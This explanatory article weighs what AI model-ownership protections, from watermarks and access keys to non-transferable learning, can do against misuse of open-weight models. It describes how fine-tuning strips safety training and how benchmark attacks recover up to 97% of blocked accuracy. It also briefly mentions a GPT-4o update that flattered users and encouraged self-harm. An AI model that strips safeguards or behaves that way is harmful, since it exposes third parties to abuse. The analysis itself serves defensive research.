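# What research on protecting ownership of AI models offers for preventing their misuse

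## What model owners protect, and what misuse of a released model is

Research on model ownership protection tries to keep a trained AI model under its maker's control, or at least to prove whose model it is. The work dates from about 2017 and usually concerns a company that has spent heavily on a model and expects a customer or a rival to copy it. Researchers have proposed hidden marks in the model, keys without which it performs badly, and training that makes it fail on data the company has not approved. A separate body of research deals with harm from models that anyone can download, such as sexual images of real people or break-ins to computer networks. Researchers there also want a model that serves some uses and resists others, so the ownership methods are worth examining. But those methods were mostly designed with a commercial copier in mind, and it is an open question how much of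 that work is effective against someone who wants to do harm.

### Weights, fine-tuning and access

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, its weights, which determine what output it gives for a given input. Training sets them. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, a survey of the ownership research, write the procedure for a model that sorts inputs into classes as

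$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(\Phi(x_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, Φ(x_i; θ) for the model's answer to the i-th of N training examples, y_i for the correct answer, and L for a measure of the error. Training adjusts θ little by little until the average error is small. For a large model this takes a big, carefully prepared dataset, a great deal of computing power and scarce expertise. Copying the finished weights takes about as much effort as copying any other large file.

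Fine-tuning runs the same training procedure again, but starts from finished weights and uses a small new dataset. It takes relatively little computation because most of the training is already done. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning popular with people who customize image models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to the model's layers. For a layer with a d × d weight matrix, the addition is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, with r much smaller than d, so training sets 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. As few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes are enough to make an image model that depicts a particular person. The result is a derivative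 model, a term that also covers models made from others by merging, pruning or compression.

Someone with white-box access to a model has its weights, so they can run it in private, inspect it, fine-tune it and pass it on. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, usually over the internet through a server that the owner runs, but they can still collect those outputs and train an imitation of the model on them. An owner who suspects theft may also have only black-box access to the suspect model if it runs on somebody else's server.

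### The owner's three tasks

Suppose a company trains an image model and puts its weights online for anyone to download, under a license that forbids resale. The company is the owner, and the model is now open-weight. A copier is someone who takes, resells or builds on the model without permission, perhaps by renaming it and charging for the pictures it generates.

Ownership verification means showing after the fact that a suspect model is the owner's model or was derived from it. The owner of the image model might have trained a watermark, an identifying signal, into its weights or behavior, and would now look for that signal in the rival service. Or the owner might rely on a fingerprint, an identifying feature the model already has. Jiang and colleagues call watermarking invasive and fingerprinting non-invasive because a watermark requires changing the model, which risks reducing its quality.

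Usage authorization controls who can run the model. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024), a paper on making models hard to reuse, describes the typical arrangement, in which the owner encrypts the network and only users with specific keys can unlock it. In the example, anyone could still download the file, but only a customer with a key would get good pictures from it.

Applicability authorization controls which data or tasks the model works on, regardless of who runs it. The full title of *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) includes the term. The owner picks a source domain, where the model should work well, and a target domain, where it should fail. For example, a company that sells a separate medical imaging product might release an image model that generates good pictures of furniture but useless X-rays.

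Ownership verification is a passive method because it detects copying after it has happened. Both kinds of authorization are active methods, which aim to prevent the unwanted use. Jiang and colleagues call the two groups "reactive" and "proactive", and class most existing methods as reactive. A passive method leaves the copy running, and any remedy comes later, from a court, a hosting site or a customer who prefers not to buy a stolen model.

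### Misuse, and why open weights make it hard to prevent

Misuse here means using a model to harm third parties, with or without the owner's permission. Someone who downloads the image model for free and fine-tunes it on twenty photographs of a neighbor to make nude pictures of her is misusing it, even though the company has lost no sale. The reseller has wronged the company but may have harmed nobody else, and one person can be both a reseller and a misuser.

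A company that keeps its model's weights private has several ways to deal with the person harassing a neighbor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why each fails once the weights are public. Filters that screen requests and outputs, for example, are programs separate from the model. A developer can release them with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

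Safeguards inside the weights, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, last somewhat longer but do not survive determined fine-tuning. In *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

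A developer also cannot take back a released model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because every existing copy would have kept working after OpenAI deleted the official page. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

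Finally, nobody centrally monitors how a released model is used. A company that sells access can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't see what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. This also weakens the evidence about misuse, since researchers can count the models people share publicly but not the ones they keep private.

People value open-weight models largely because of this same lack of control. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a system close to the leading ones.

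### Documented cases

There are many real cases like the neighbor's. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and Hugging Face, the main general site for sharing AI models, and found almost 35,000 downloadable derivative models for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers examined about 2,000 of these models more closely and found that 96% depicted women. For ethical reasons, they generated no images themselves and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, many of which suggested sexual use. Both sites already prohibited such models.

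In May 2025 Civitai, the main site for finding AI models of real people, banned all such models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* gives the site's reasons as pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users responded by downloading more than 5,000 of the models and uploading them to Hugging Face, where Civitai could not remove them.

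Bengio and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders on the dark web work together on custom models and trade them, according to a study by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that tracks such material (reported in Euronews, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the foundation's latest count as 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The count covers every kind of AI tool, so it does not show how much of the rise is due to open models.

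The best figures for text models come from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 copies per original. These are counts of pages, which a language model sorted, and some pages may hold the same weights. Most of the people who remove safeguards do not make the compressed copies. More than a thousand accounts produced originals, 61% of them only one, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Once copies are in several accounts and on several sites, the model stays available even if the original is removed.

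How people use these models is less clear. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful ends. The 3,471 originals therefore show that removing safeguards is now routine, not that each model has been misused. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before a tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

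Some harmful use may need no derivative model. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to paid model services. The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack was new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Two facts complicate any technical fix. Some of the models supplied to attackers are closed, so no change to open models would affect them. The frameworks also began as tools for security testers, who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its flaws, and a model that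 could not help the attackers would probably be of little help to the testers either.

### Two lines of research begin to meet

In 2021, ownership researchers were not yet writing about the misuse of released models. The ethics statement of *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) presents the method as a remedy for weak protection of intellectual property. The danger it discusses is that a malicious trainer might use the method to plant a hidden trigger in a model and then release it. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey of the work that followed, lists defense against harmful fine-tuning as an application alongside the two ownership uses, because one can treat harmful data as the target domain.

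On December 6, 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted the *Lock-LLM* (2025) workshop on preventing "unauthorized knowledge use" from large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The organizers asked for models that outsiders cannot distill (imitate by training on their outputs), fine-tune, compress, edit or use. They traced both intellectual property theft and the bypassing of safety training to the same unauthorized operations. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, a keynote speaker, also co-authored Casper and colleagues' paper on open-weight risks.

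The workshop is good evidence that research on model ownership and research on misuse share an agenda, but only weak evidence that they share solutions. Its call for papers lists watermarking and fingerprinting under "un-usable" models, and the summary describes that topic as preventing misuse. But a watermark does not make a model unusable, so the neighbor's harasser can run a watermarked image model as well as an unmarked one. The word "unauthorized" also obscures the difference between using a model without permission and using it to cause harm, since the harasser may have had full permission to download the model.

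### When a technique carries over

A technique for protecting model ownership can also help prevent misuse if it still works against an attacker who has the weights, does not fear the owner, and needs to succeed only once. The burden it places on harmless users must also be acceptable.

An attacker who has the weights can bypass any protection that runs on the owner's server or in a detachable program. Enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard now known, so the useful measure of a safeguard is how much data, computing power and skill an attacker needs to defeat it. For the image model, an attacker now needs about twenty pictures and fifteen minutes, and a technique has to raise those requirements considerably before it changes what people do.

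Passive methods work mainly by making people fear what the owner could do. A company that resells a stolen model can be found, and it has revenue to lose if the owner proves where the model came from. An anonymous person making pictures at home has little reason to care whose model it is. Proof of origin could still help others, such as a hosting site that wants to find copies of a model it has banned, but then the protection comes from the site's action.

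The figures from 10a Labs show that after one person strips a model's safeguards, others repackage the result and people with no technical skill download it. A defense that stops 99 attackers in 100 may therefore protect a business quite well but do very little to protect the public if the hundredth attacker shares the result.

Thinking like a model's owner is least reliable as a guide when judging how a protection affects harmless users. Jiang and colleagues consider it a merit of an active method that unauthorized users get poor results, which is right for a seller of keys. But an open release is meant for the users without a key. A farm supplier who fine-tunes the image model on photographs of cows for a catalog does the same thing, technically, as the man with twenty photographs of his neighbor, so a model that nobody can fine-tune stops both of them.

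## The copier and the misuser: two different adversaries

Papers on computer security usually state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. Researchers then test their defense against that attacker, and a good result is only weak evidence that the defense would stop a different one. Papers on model ownership mostly describe a dishonest competitor. A man who wants to use twenty photographs of his neighbor to generate fake ones has a different goal and less to fear than that competitor.

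### Profit and harm

The copier's motive is money. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021), a watermarking paper, describes someone who cannot build a first-rate model and hopes to profit from another company's without paying a fee. In *Watermarking Diffusion Model* (2023), a paper on image generators, the copier wants to avoid the cost of training. According to Jiang and colleagues, some thieves pose as customers, then rebrand what they received and resell it.

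*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives a threat model for misuse. Its attacker wants a language model to cause harm or help with crimes that safety training would otherwise make it refuse, such as writing phishing messages that trick people into handing over passwords. The attacker does not need stealth because they fine-tune the model after its release and nobody inspects the result.

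The two goals lead to different ideas of success. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, attackers who remove an owner's mark want to "create pirated models without watermarks or fingerprints while possessing the same performance". *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which tests eleven watermarking schemes, counts an attack as successful only if the mark is gone and the copy is about as accurate as the original. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) assumes a copier who is "not willing to sacrifice model functionality". *EverTracer* (2025), on fingerprints for language models, allows for a copier who gives up a little quality to remove the fingerprint.

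Some defenses depend on the copier's need for quality. Li and colleagues embed their watermark during the model's initial training, so that trying to overwrite it ruins the model's normal accuracy. That would deter a reseller, whose customers expect the whole product to work. But a harasser who only needs pictures of one woman loses nothing if the model can no longer draw unrelated things such as furniture.

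A misuser still needs a model that is good at the harmful task. In *TamperBench*, a set of stress tests for open language models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and loses no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They concede that this limit "may not be a general requirement for a successful attack", but they impose it because attacks without it produced some models that complied readily and were probably too damaged to be of much practical help. How much general ability a misuser needs depends on the harm. Breaking into a network takes reasoning and programming, so a defense that makes tampering damage the whole model might hinder a hacker but hardly affect a harasser.

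### Access, data and budget

Ownership papers make different assumptions about the copier's access to the model. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) protects a model that stays on the owner's server. The system gives wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries, chosen in secret, so that anyone who trains an imitation on the answers also gives it a watermark. This defense assumes the copier has only black-box access, so it doesn't apply to an open release. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assumes a thief who has the weights of an image model and can fine-tune, prune or compress them. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same white-box access, so this assumption applies unchanged to misuse.

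The assumption about data applies only partly to the misuser. Lukas and colleagues give their attacker correct labels for at most a third of the available data, since "otherwise, they could train their own model". *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* goes further, giving the copier the expertise and computing power to train a model, so lack of data is the only reason to take someone else's. The harasser also lacks data, because he could never assemble the collection of pictures needed to train an image model.

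For the attack itself, however, he needs examples of the harmful task. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker has enough of them. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* calls it a "strong assumption" that an attacker holds labeled data from the target domain, and considers unlabeled data more realistic. That may be true of a copier who wants to move a product classifier into a new market, but twenty photographs are enough for harassment, and researchers have published datasets of toxic text. Examples of fraud are harder to find, according to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, so a shortage of data may limit some kinds of misuse.

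Assumptions about computing power vary most. Lukas and colleagues set no limit and simply record how long each attack takes compared with training a new model. The immunization paper assumes a budget too small to train a large language model from scratch but large enough for some fine-tuning, and it defines two grades of protection by that budget. Let M*ₜ be the protected model after an attacker has trained it for t steps on harmful data D, let f measure how harmful its output is, and let φ be the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that

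$$f(M^*_t, D) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so no amount of this training makes the model harmful. Weak resistance means that the inequality holds up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond what the attacker can afford. Current defenses aim at the weak kind. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, describes its own method as slowing harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

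A defender who settles for weak resistance has to decide how much delay is enough. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) use the resources needed to train from scratch as their standard in *SOPHON*, a method for making models resist fine-tuning on chosen tasks. Their adversary wants a model that performs well in a "restricted domain", such as unsafe images. The adversary may know about the protection and can use any fine-tuning strategy on a public model. In their tests, the adversary also gets half of the training data for the restricted task, up to 80,000 pictures of faces. The defense succeeds if fine-tuning involves "a comparable or even greater overhead than training the model" from scratch. They argue that the adversary then has "no incentive" to fine-tune the protected model. If fine-tuning the protected model still works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the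 unprotected model, they call it a partial success for the adversary.

An owner can reasonably settle for a defense that forces a copier to start from scratch, because the copier then gains nothing from the owner's work. Whether that is enough to protect the public depends on how hard it is to train a model from scratch. Almost nobody can train a leading language model, so a defense that met this standard for one would keep nearly every misuser from using it. Small models are easier to train. In the SOPHON experiments, a model trained from scratch handled pictures of faces fairly well, so an attacker who gave up on the protected model could still have had a usable one.

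The standard also leaves out a cheaper alternative, which is to fine-tune another developer's unprotected model. A copier who does that is no longer a problem for the owner, but the harasser can still use the other model against his neighbor.

### When the threat of being caught works

Ownership researchers seldom expect to make copying impossible. The 2025 survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* recommends detecting copies and taking legal action as more practical than trying to prevent theft entirely. Lukas and colleagues call detection a "powerful deterrent". Li and colleagues want removing a watermark to cost more than a reasonable license fee, so that a would-be copier pays the fee instead.

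The reasoning fits in one inequality. A copier who thinks only about money desists when

$$G < C + pF$$

where G is the expected gain, C the cost of the attack, p the chance that the owner detects the copy and proves the case, and F the penalty. Suppose a reseller expects to earn $200,000 from the image model, would spend $20,000 on removing its watermark, and faces a penalty of $1 million. Any chance of detection above 18% makes the plan a losing one. The watermark can therefore be far from perfect and still do its job. Without the threat of a penalty, removal would have to cost more than $200,000 to have the same effect.

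Much of the ownership research is meant to raise p. In Szyller and colleagues' scheme, a judge sends test queries to the suspect service, and the watermark identifies the customer whose queries trained the copy. In Jiang, Xiong and colleagues' scheme, the verifier is a judge or court that can examine both models' weights. Someone must know that the suspect model exists before either procedure can start. Szyller and colleagues explicitly consider only a copier who offers the imitation to the public, because that does the owner's business the most damage, and not one who keeps it for private use.

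The harasser is a private user, so p is close to zero. F, the penalty the owner could obtain, is also small, because the harasser downloaded the model for free and earned nothing from it. pF is therefore negligible, and the condition reduces to G < C. Li and colleagues' license fee doesn't affect him either, because he already has the model and doesn't want permission to sell it. He may well fear the police, but their investigation would start from the pictures and the victim's complaint, and proof of which company trained the model would add little to it.

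Some misusers are easier to reach. A website that sells nude pictures of real people has customers and takes payments, so p and F may both be substantial for its operator. The terms vanish when a misuser is anonymous and has no business to lose, not simply because the misuser intends harm.

Sharing weakens what remains, because only the first person to break the protection has to bear C. It does not weaken the penalty for copiers in the same way, because each reseller risks one, even if someone else removed the protection from their copy. An anonymous misuser faces only the technical work of breaking the protection, which sharing can reduce to almost nothing.

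### Ten successes in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people try to break the image model's protection and it stops 99% of them, so ten succeed. If all 1,000 are copiers, and each success costs the company $5,000 in fees, the protection cuts the company's losses from $5 million to $50,000. If all 1,000 are misusers, there are still ten harmful models, and because these can be copied without limit, the 990 people who failed can download one.

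If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. The barrier would have to stop about 99.93% of attempts to have an even chance of letting nobody through, and about 99.99% to have a 90% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, since a method that works for one attacker usually works for the next. But some successes are not worth sharing, because few other people want pictures of one harasser's neighbor. If each harasser had to defeat the barrier himself, a 99% barrier would spare 990 of 1,000 victims, a very good result. But one skilled person could restore the model's general ability to produce nude pictures and publish that version, and the rest would only have to add their own photographs. The 10a Labs figures on text models suggest this division of labor is realistic.

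An owner can therefore judge a defense by how well it stops typical attackers, but the public has to judge it by the best attack. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and scored the resulting model from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They report the average score over malicious attacks, which indicates how much searching an attacker might have to do, and the worst case. The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, including five with special defenses added by researchers.

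### Permission and harm

The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* gives the potential for misuse as a reason for protecting copyright, along with development costs and commercial value. But whether someone has permission to use a model and whether their use causes harm are separate questions, so there are four cases to consider.

| | Harmless use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
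| Authorized | A farm supplier makes a catalog with a model it may use | A paying customer commits fraud |
| Unauthorized | A clinic reads scans with a pirated model | A thief uses a stolen model to break into networks |

The owner wants to stop everything in the bottom row, and the public wants to stop everything in the right-hand column. A method that checks permission gives both of them the right answer for the farm supplier and the thief, but it gives the public the wrong answer in the other two cases.

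A key that unlocks the model works for a paying customer who commits fraud as it does for any other customer, and a watermark only proves who owns the model, which nobody disputes. Jiang and colleagues point out that usage authorization leaves customers free to apply a model to whatever they like, which is why researchers went on to develop applicability authorization. The company could forbid fraud in its license, which would make the use unauthorized, but the key would still work. To stop the fraud, a technique has to respond to the task, and someone has to decide in advance which tasks count as harmful. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* presents its own problem as domain authorization in which harm is the forbidden domain, and acknowledges that people disagree about what harm is.

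A clinic that reads scans with a pirated model owes the model's owner a fee, but its patients may be better off for its use. A lock can deny the clinic good results either by preventing the model from starting or by making its readings slightly worse. If the model won't start, the clinic can buy a license or send the scans elsewhere. But doctors may not notice slightly worse readings, so the lock itself could injure someone. For this kind of use, a lock that visibly stops the model is much safer than one that quietly degrades its output.

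The licensed researcher begins as an authorized, harmless user, but then her copy leaks and strangers use it without permission, for both good and bad purposes. DeepMarks, a scheme in Jiang and colleagues' survey, writes a different binary code into the weights of each customer's copy, so the owner can tell from a leaked file whose copy it was. This deters the researcher much as it would a reseller. She has a name, an employer and a contract, which gives her good reason to guard the file, and preventing a leak protects the public as well as the owner. However, Jiang and colleagues note that fine-tuning readily removes the code, and identifying the researcher does not bring back the leaked copies.

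This kind of tracing also requires a short list of people who hold the weights, which an open release doesn't have. It could be useful earlier, during the staged releases that Casper and colleagues discuss, in which a developer grants partial access before publishing the full model.

An experiment from the ownership literature is informative about misuse when its attacker has the weights but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Researchers need to repeat it with a different attacker if the defense relies on the copy appearing in public, on a user worth suing, or on a buyer who expects the whole model to work. If the defense only checks who has permission, repeating the experiment will not help, because the fraudulent customer passes the check.

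## Non-transferable learning: training a model to fail on chosen data

Non-transferable learning (NTL) achieves applicability authorization by training the model's weights so that it fails on the target domain. Paying customers who try the forbidden task get the same poor results as thieves, and someone who downloads the model cannot switch the failure off as they could a separate filter. Both properties could help prevent misuse, but they are of little use if someone who has the weights can train the failure away, and most tests so far suggest that this is fairly easy.

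### How the training works

Developers usually want a model to work on unfamiliar data. For example, a model trained to read digits on scanned envelopes should ideally also read house numbers in street photographs. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Lixu Wang and colleagues at Northwestern University set out to prevent this kind of transfer in image classifiers.

The model has two parts. The feature extractor, Φ, turns an image x into a list of numbers, z = Φ(x), which is the model's internal representation of the image. The classifier, Ω, turns that representation into a probability for each class. The model is trained on labeled images from the source domain and from an auxiliary domain, which stands in for the data the owner wants to forbid. An owner who has examples of the target domain uses those as the auxiliary domain.

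Wang and colleagues measure the error in each domain with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities match the correct answer and grows as they move away from it. If L_S is the average error on the source domain and L_A the average error on the auxiliary domain, the simplest objective is

$$L^{*} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_A)$$

Minimizing this number lowers the source error and raises the auxiliary error. The constant α, 0.1 in the experiments, sets how much the second goal counts. The auxiliary error has no upper limit, so without the cap β, set to 1, the model could keep lowering the number by getting worse at the forbidden images while neglecting the permitted ones.

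A model could satisfy this objective if only its classifier, the top part of the model, learned to answer wrongly, while its extractor still represented forbidden images as usefully as before. Someone with a few labeled forbidden images could then retrain the classifier and recover the lost ability. To prevent this, non-transferable learning also trains the extractor to represent the two domains differently.

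They measure that difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar two representations are, on average, when both images come from the same domain with how similar they are when the images come from different domains:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{S,S}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{S,A}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{A,A}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big]$$

Here E stands for an average, and its subscripts show which domains the representations z and z′ come from. The exponential is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. If the extractor treats both domains alike, the three terms cancel and the MMD is 0. Suppose instead that all source images land on one point and all auxiliary images on another, 1.18 units away. The similarity within each domain is then 1, the similarity across domains is about 0.25, and the MMD is 1 − 2 × 0.25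 + 1 = 1.5. (In the experiments the researchers combined five versions of this measure with different widths, and the exact choice made almost no difference.)

They scale and cap the MMD to get a distance term, L_dis = min(1, 0.1 × MMD), which is 0.15 in this example. The full objective multiplies the auxiliary error by that distance:

$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{dis})$$

With L_S = 0.05 and L_A = 8, the product is 0.1 × 8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which is below the cap of 1, so L = 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07. If the model represented both domains identically, L_dis would be 0 and L would be 0.05, however wrong the model's answers were. Errors on forbidden images therefore reduce L only if the model also represents those images differently from the allowed ones.

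Wang and colleagues support the extra term with a result from information theory. Let I(a; b) be the mutual information of a and b, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Let n indicate which domain an image comes from, and y its correct label. Then

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(z;y\,|\,n)$$

Increasing the MMD increases the information that the representation contains about the domain, provided that the two domains have the same number of samples and each is spread symmetrically around its center. Raising the auxiliary error lowers the last term, which only raises the limit on how much of this information the representation can contain.

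### Known and unknown targets

In the target-specified version described so far, the owner knows what to forbid and has examples of it. Wang and colleagues tested this version on five collections of digit images, using each as the source and each of the other four as the target. One collection, MNIST-M, puts the handwritten digits of another, MNIST, on varied backgrounds. After ordinary training on MNIST-M, a model classified 97.0% of the plain MNIST digits correctly. After NTL, it classified 11.7% correctly, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. Across all 20 pairs, target accuracy after NTL was between 6.8% and 19.1%.

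In the source-only version, the owner has no examples of the target and generates substitute data instead. The researchers first train a generator, a network that produces new images, to imitate the source domain. They then adjust it so that its images move away from the source in controlled steps, again measured by the MMD, while another condition keeps each digit recognizable. They use five distances and four directions, which gives 20 kinds of substitute data, and train the model to fail on all of them.

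This worked nearly as well on digits. Target accuracy ended below 21% in 19 of the 20 pairs, and the model trained on MNIST-M fell to 14.7% on MNIST. The exception was a model trained on synthetic digits, which still classified 39.2% of MNIST correctly, compared with 60.4% after ordinary training. Evidently the generated images did not cover the way that model represents plain handwriting.

The source-only version needs no harmful examples, but it makes the model fail on everything that differs from the source. An owner who sells a model for one narrow job may want that. Wang and colleagues also use this version with an authorization patch, a mark on the input that makes the model work. But someone who releases a general image model wants it to handle almost anything except a few harmful tasks. With the source-only version, the model would fail on the farm supplier's cows merely because the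 developer had not thought of them. The target-specified version is therefore the relevant one for open models, and it needs examples of the harm.

### Later variants

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* shows that most later methods follow the same template of minimizing the source error minus some multiple of the target error. They differ mainly in whether they act on the model's outputs, its internal features, or the choice of which weights to keep.

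Methods that act on outputs are the most common. *Model Barrier* (2023) introduced CUTI-domain, a method that combines the style of source images with the content of target images to build an artificial domain between the two. The model then learns to fail on both the artificial domain and the target. *Say No to Freeloader* (2024) develops this into CUPI-domain, which also stores features from earlier in training to make the artificial domain more stable, and has separate versions for known and unknown targets.

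Both methods push the model away from the right answer without specifying a wrong one, and such training may not converge. Other methods supply a specific wrong answer. H-NTL separates an image's content from its style and trains the model to judge target images by style alone, which is a poor guide to what they show. Another method, DSO, assigns each image the label that follows the correct one in the list. According to *Patronus* (2025), a paper on protecting image generators, DSO also reduces the need for forbidden data because it degrades the model on a range of domains around the source.

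The next-label trick shows that low accuracy can be misleading. A model that calls every 3 a 4 and every 4 a 5 has an accuracy of zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can correct it by subtracting one. *Non-transferable Pruning* makes the general point that a model can have a large error on the target data because it attaches wrong labels to perfectly distinct features, which still help an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

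That is the argument for acting on features directly, as the original method already does through the MMD. A variant for classifying text trains an additional classifier to tell the two domains apart, which encourages distinct representations. *Non-transferable Pruning* goes further and tries to make the classes within the target domain indistinguishable from one another. It adds this penalty to the objective:

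$$R = \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c - \bar z\|}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|z_i - \bar z_c\|}$$

The numerator measures how far the average representation of each class, z̄_c, lies from the average over all classes, z̄. The denominator measures how widely the representations of a class's images scatter around their average. γ is a weight. Making R small moves the classes closer together and spreads each one out, until they overlap. With two equally large classes, some network can in theory make them completely indistinguishable. If training achieved this, an attacker would have no hidden pattern to relabel and would have to retrain the extractor.

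Pruning means setting weights to zero. *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) is based on the hypothesis that some of a trained model's weights matter only for particular domains. It keeps the finished model's weights fixed and learns a mask that switches some of them off, reducing performance on the target domain but not on the source. One version generates imitation source images, so it doesn't need the original training data, and another needs no real data at all. A developer could therefore add this protection to a finished model without retraining it, which would be especially useful for a large model. *Non-transferable Pruning* combines pruning with the feature penalty and by default removes up to 99% of the weights, on the theory that a model reduced to what the source task needs has little left that anyone could adapt to another task.

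### NTLBench

A barrier that lowers accuracy at first may not survive an attack, and researchers were slow to test this. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* lists eleven papers on the method and its variants. Four tested fine-tuning on source data, three tested fine-tuning on target data, and none tested both. Early results were encouraging, since ordinary fine-tuning on as much as 30% of the source data did not restore accuracy on the target task. But that result doesn't cover attackers who have target data, such as someone with twenty photographs of a neighbor.

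To make the methods comparable, the same survey introduced a benchmark, NTLBench. It covers nine image datasets, five methods and 15 attacks in three classes:

- Five attacks fine-tune the model on source data, so the attacker needs nothing from the forbidden domain.
- Four fine-tune it on labeled target data.
- Six use target data without labels, by means of techniques that other researchers developed for adapting a finished model to new surroundings.

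The benchmark allows more than 40,000 combinations of methods, data, models and attacks, but the published attack results all come from one pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain small photographs in ten classes. Each attacker had 10% of the training data and at most 50 passes through it, and the experiments ran on a consumer graphics card. Ziming Hong, the benchmark's first author, also led the work on H-NTL and on the most successful of the source-data attacks, so the comparison is not wholly independent, although H-NTL also performed badly in it.

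Before any attack, the barriers work on average. Over the nine datasets, ordinarily trained models scored 83.0% on the source and 43.0% on the target. CUTI-domain, the best method overall, reduced target accuracy to 12.2% and source accuracy to 76.9%. But some methods failed on the more varied datasets. On Office-Home, which contains household objects in several visual styles, the original NTL method reduced target accuracy only from 36.9% to 32.4%, while CUPI-domain cut source accuracy from 66.4% to 11.6%. On DomainNet, also a varied dataset, the original method left source accuracy at 7.6%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training. The nearly perfect digit results are therefore a poor guide to how well these methods would work on a general image model.

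### What attackers recovered

The table gives the highest target accuracy that each class of attack reached against four of the methods. A model with no barrier scored 65.7% on the same target.

| Method | Before attack | Source data | Labeled target data | Unlabeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (2021) | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
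| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Each method held up fairly well against some attacks. CUTI-domain, for example, looks strong against attacks that use labeled target data. But an attacker can choose which attack to use, and the most effective attack on each method restored 77% to 97% of the accuracy that the method had removed.

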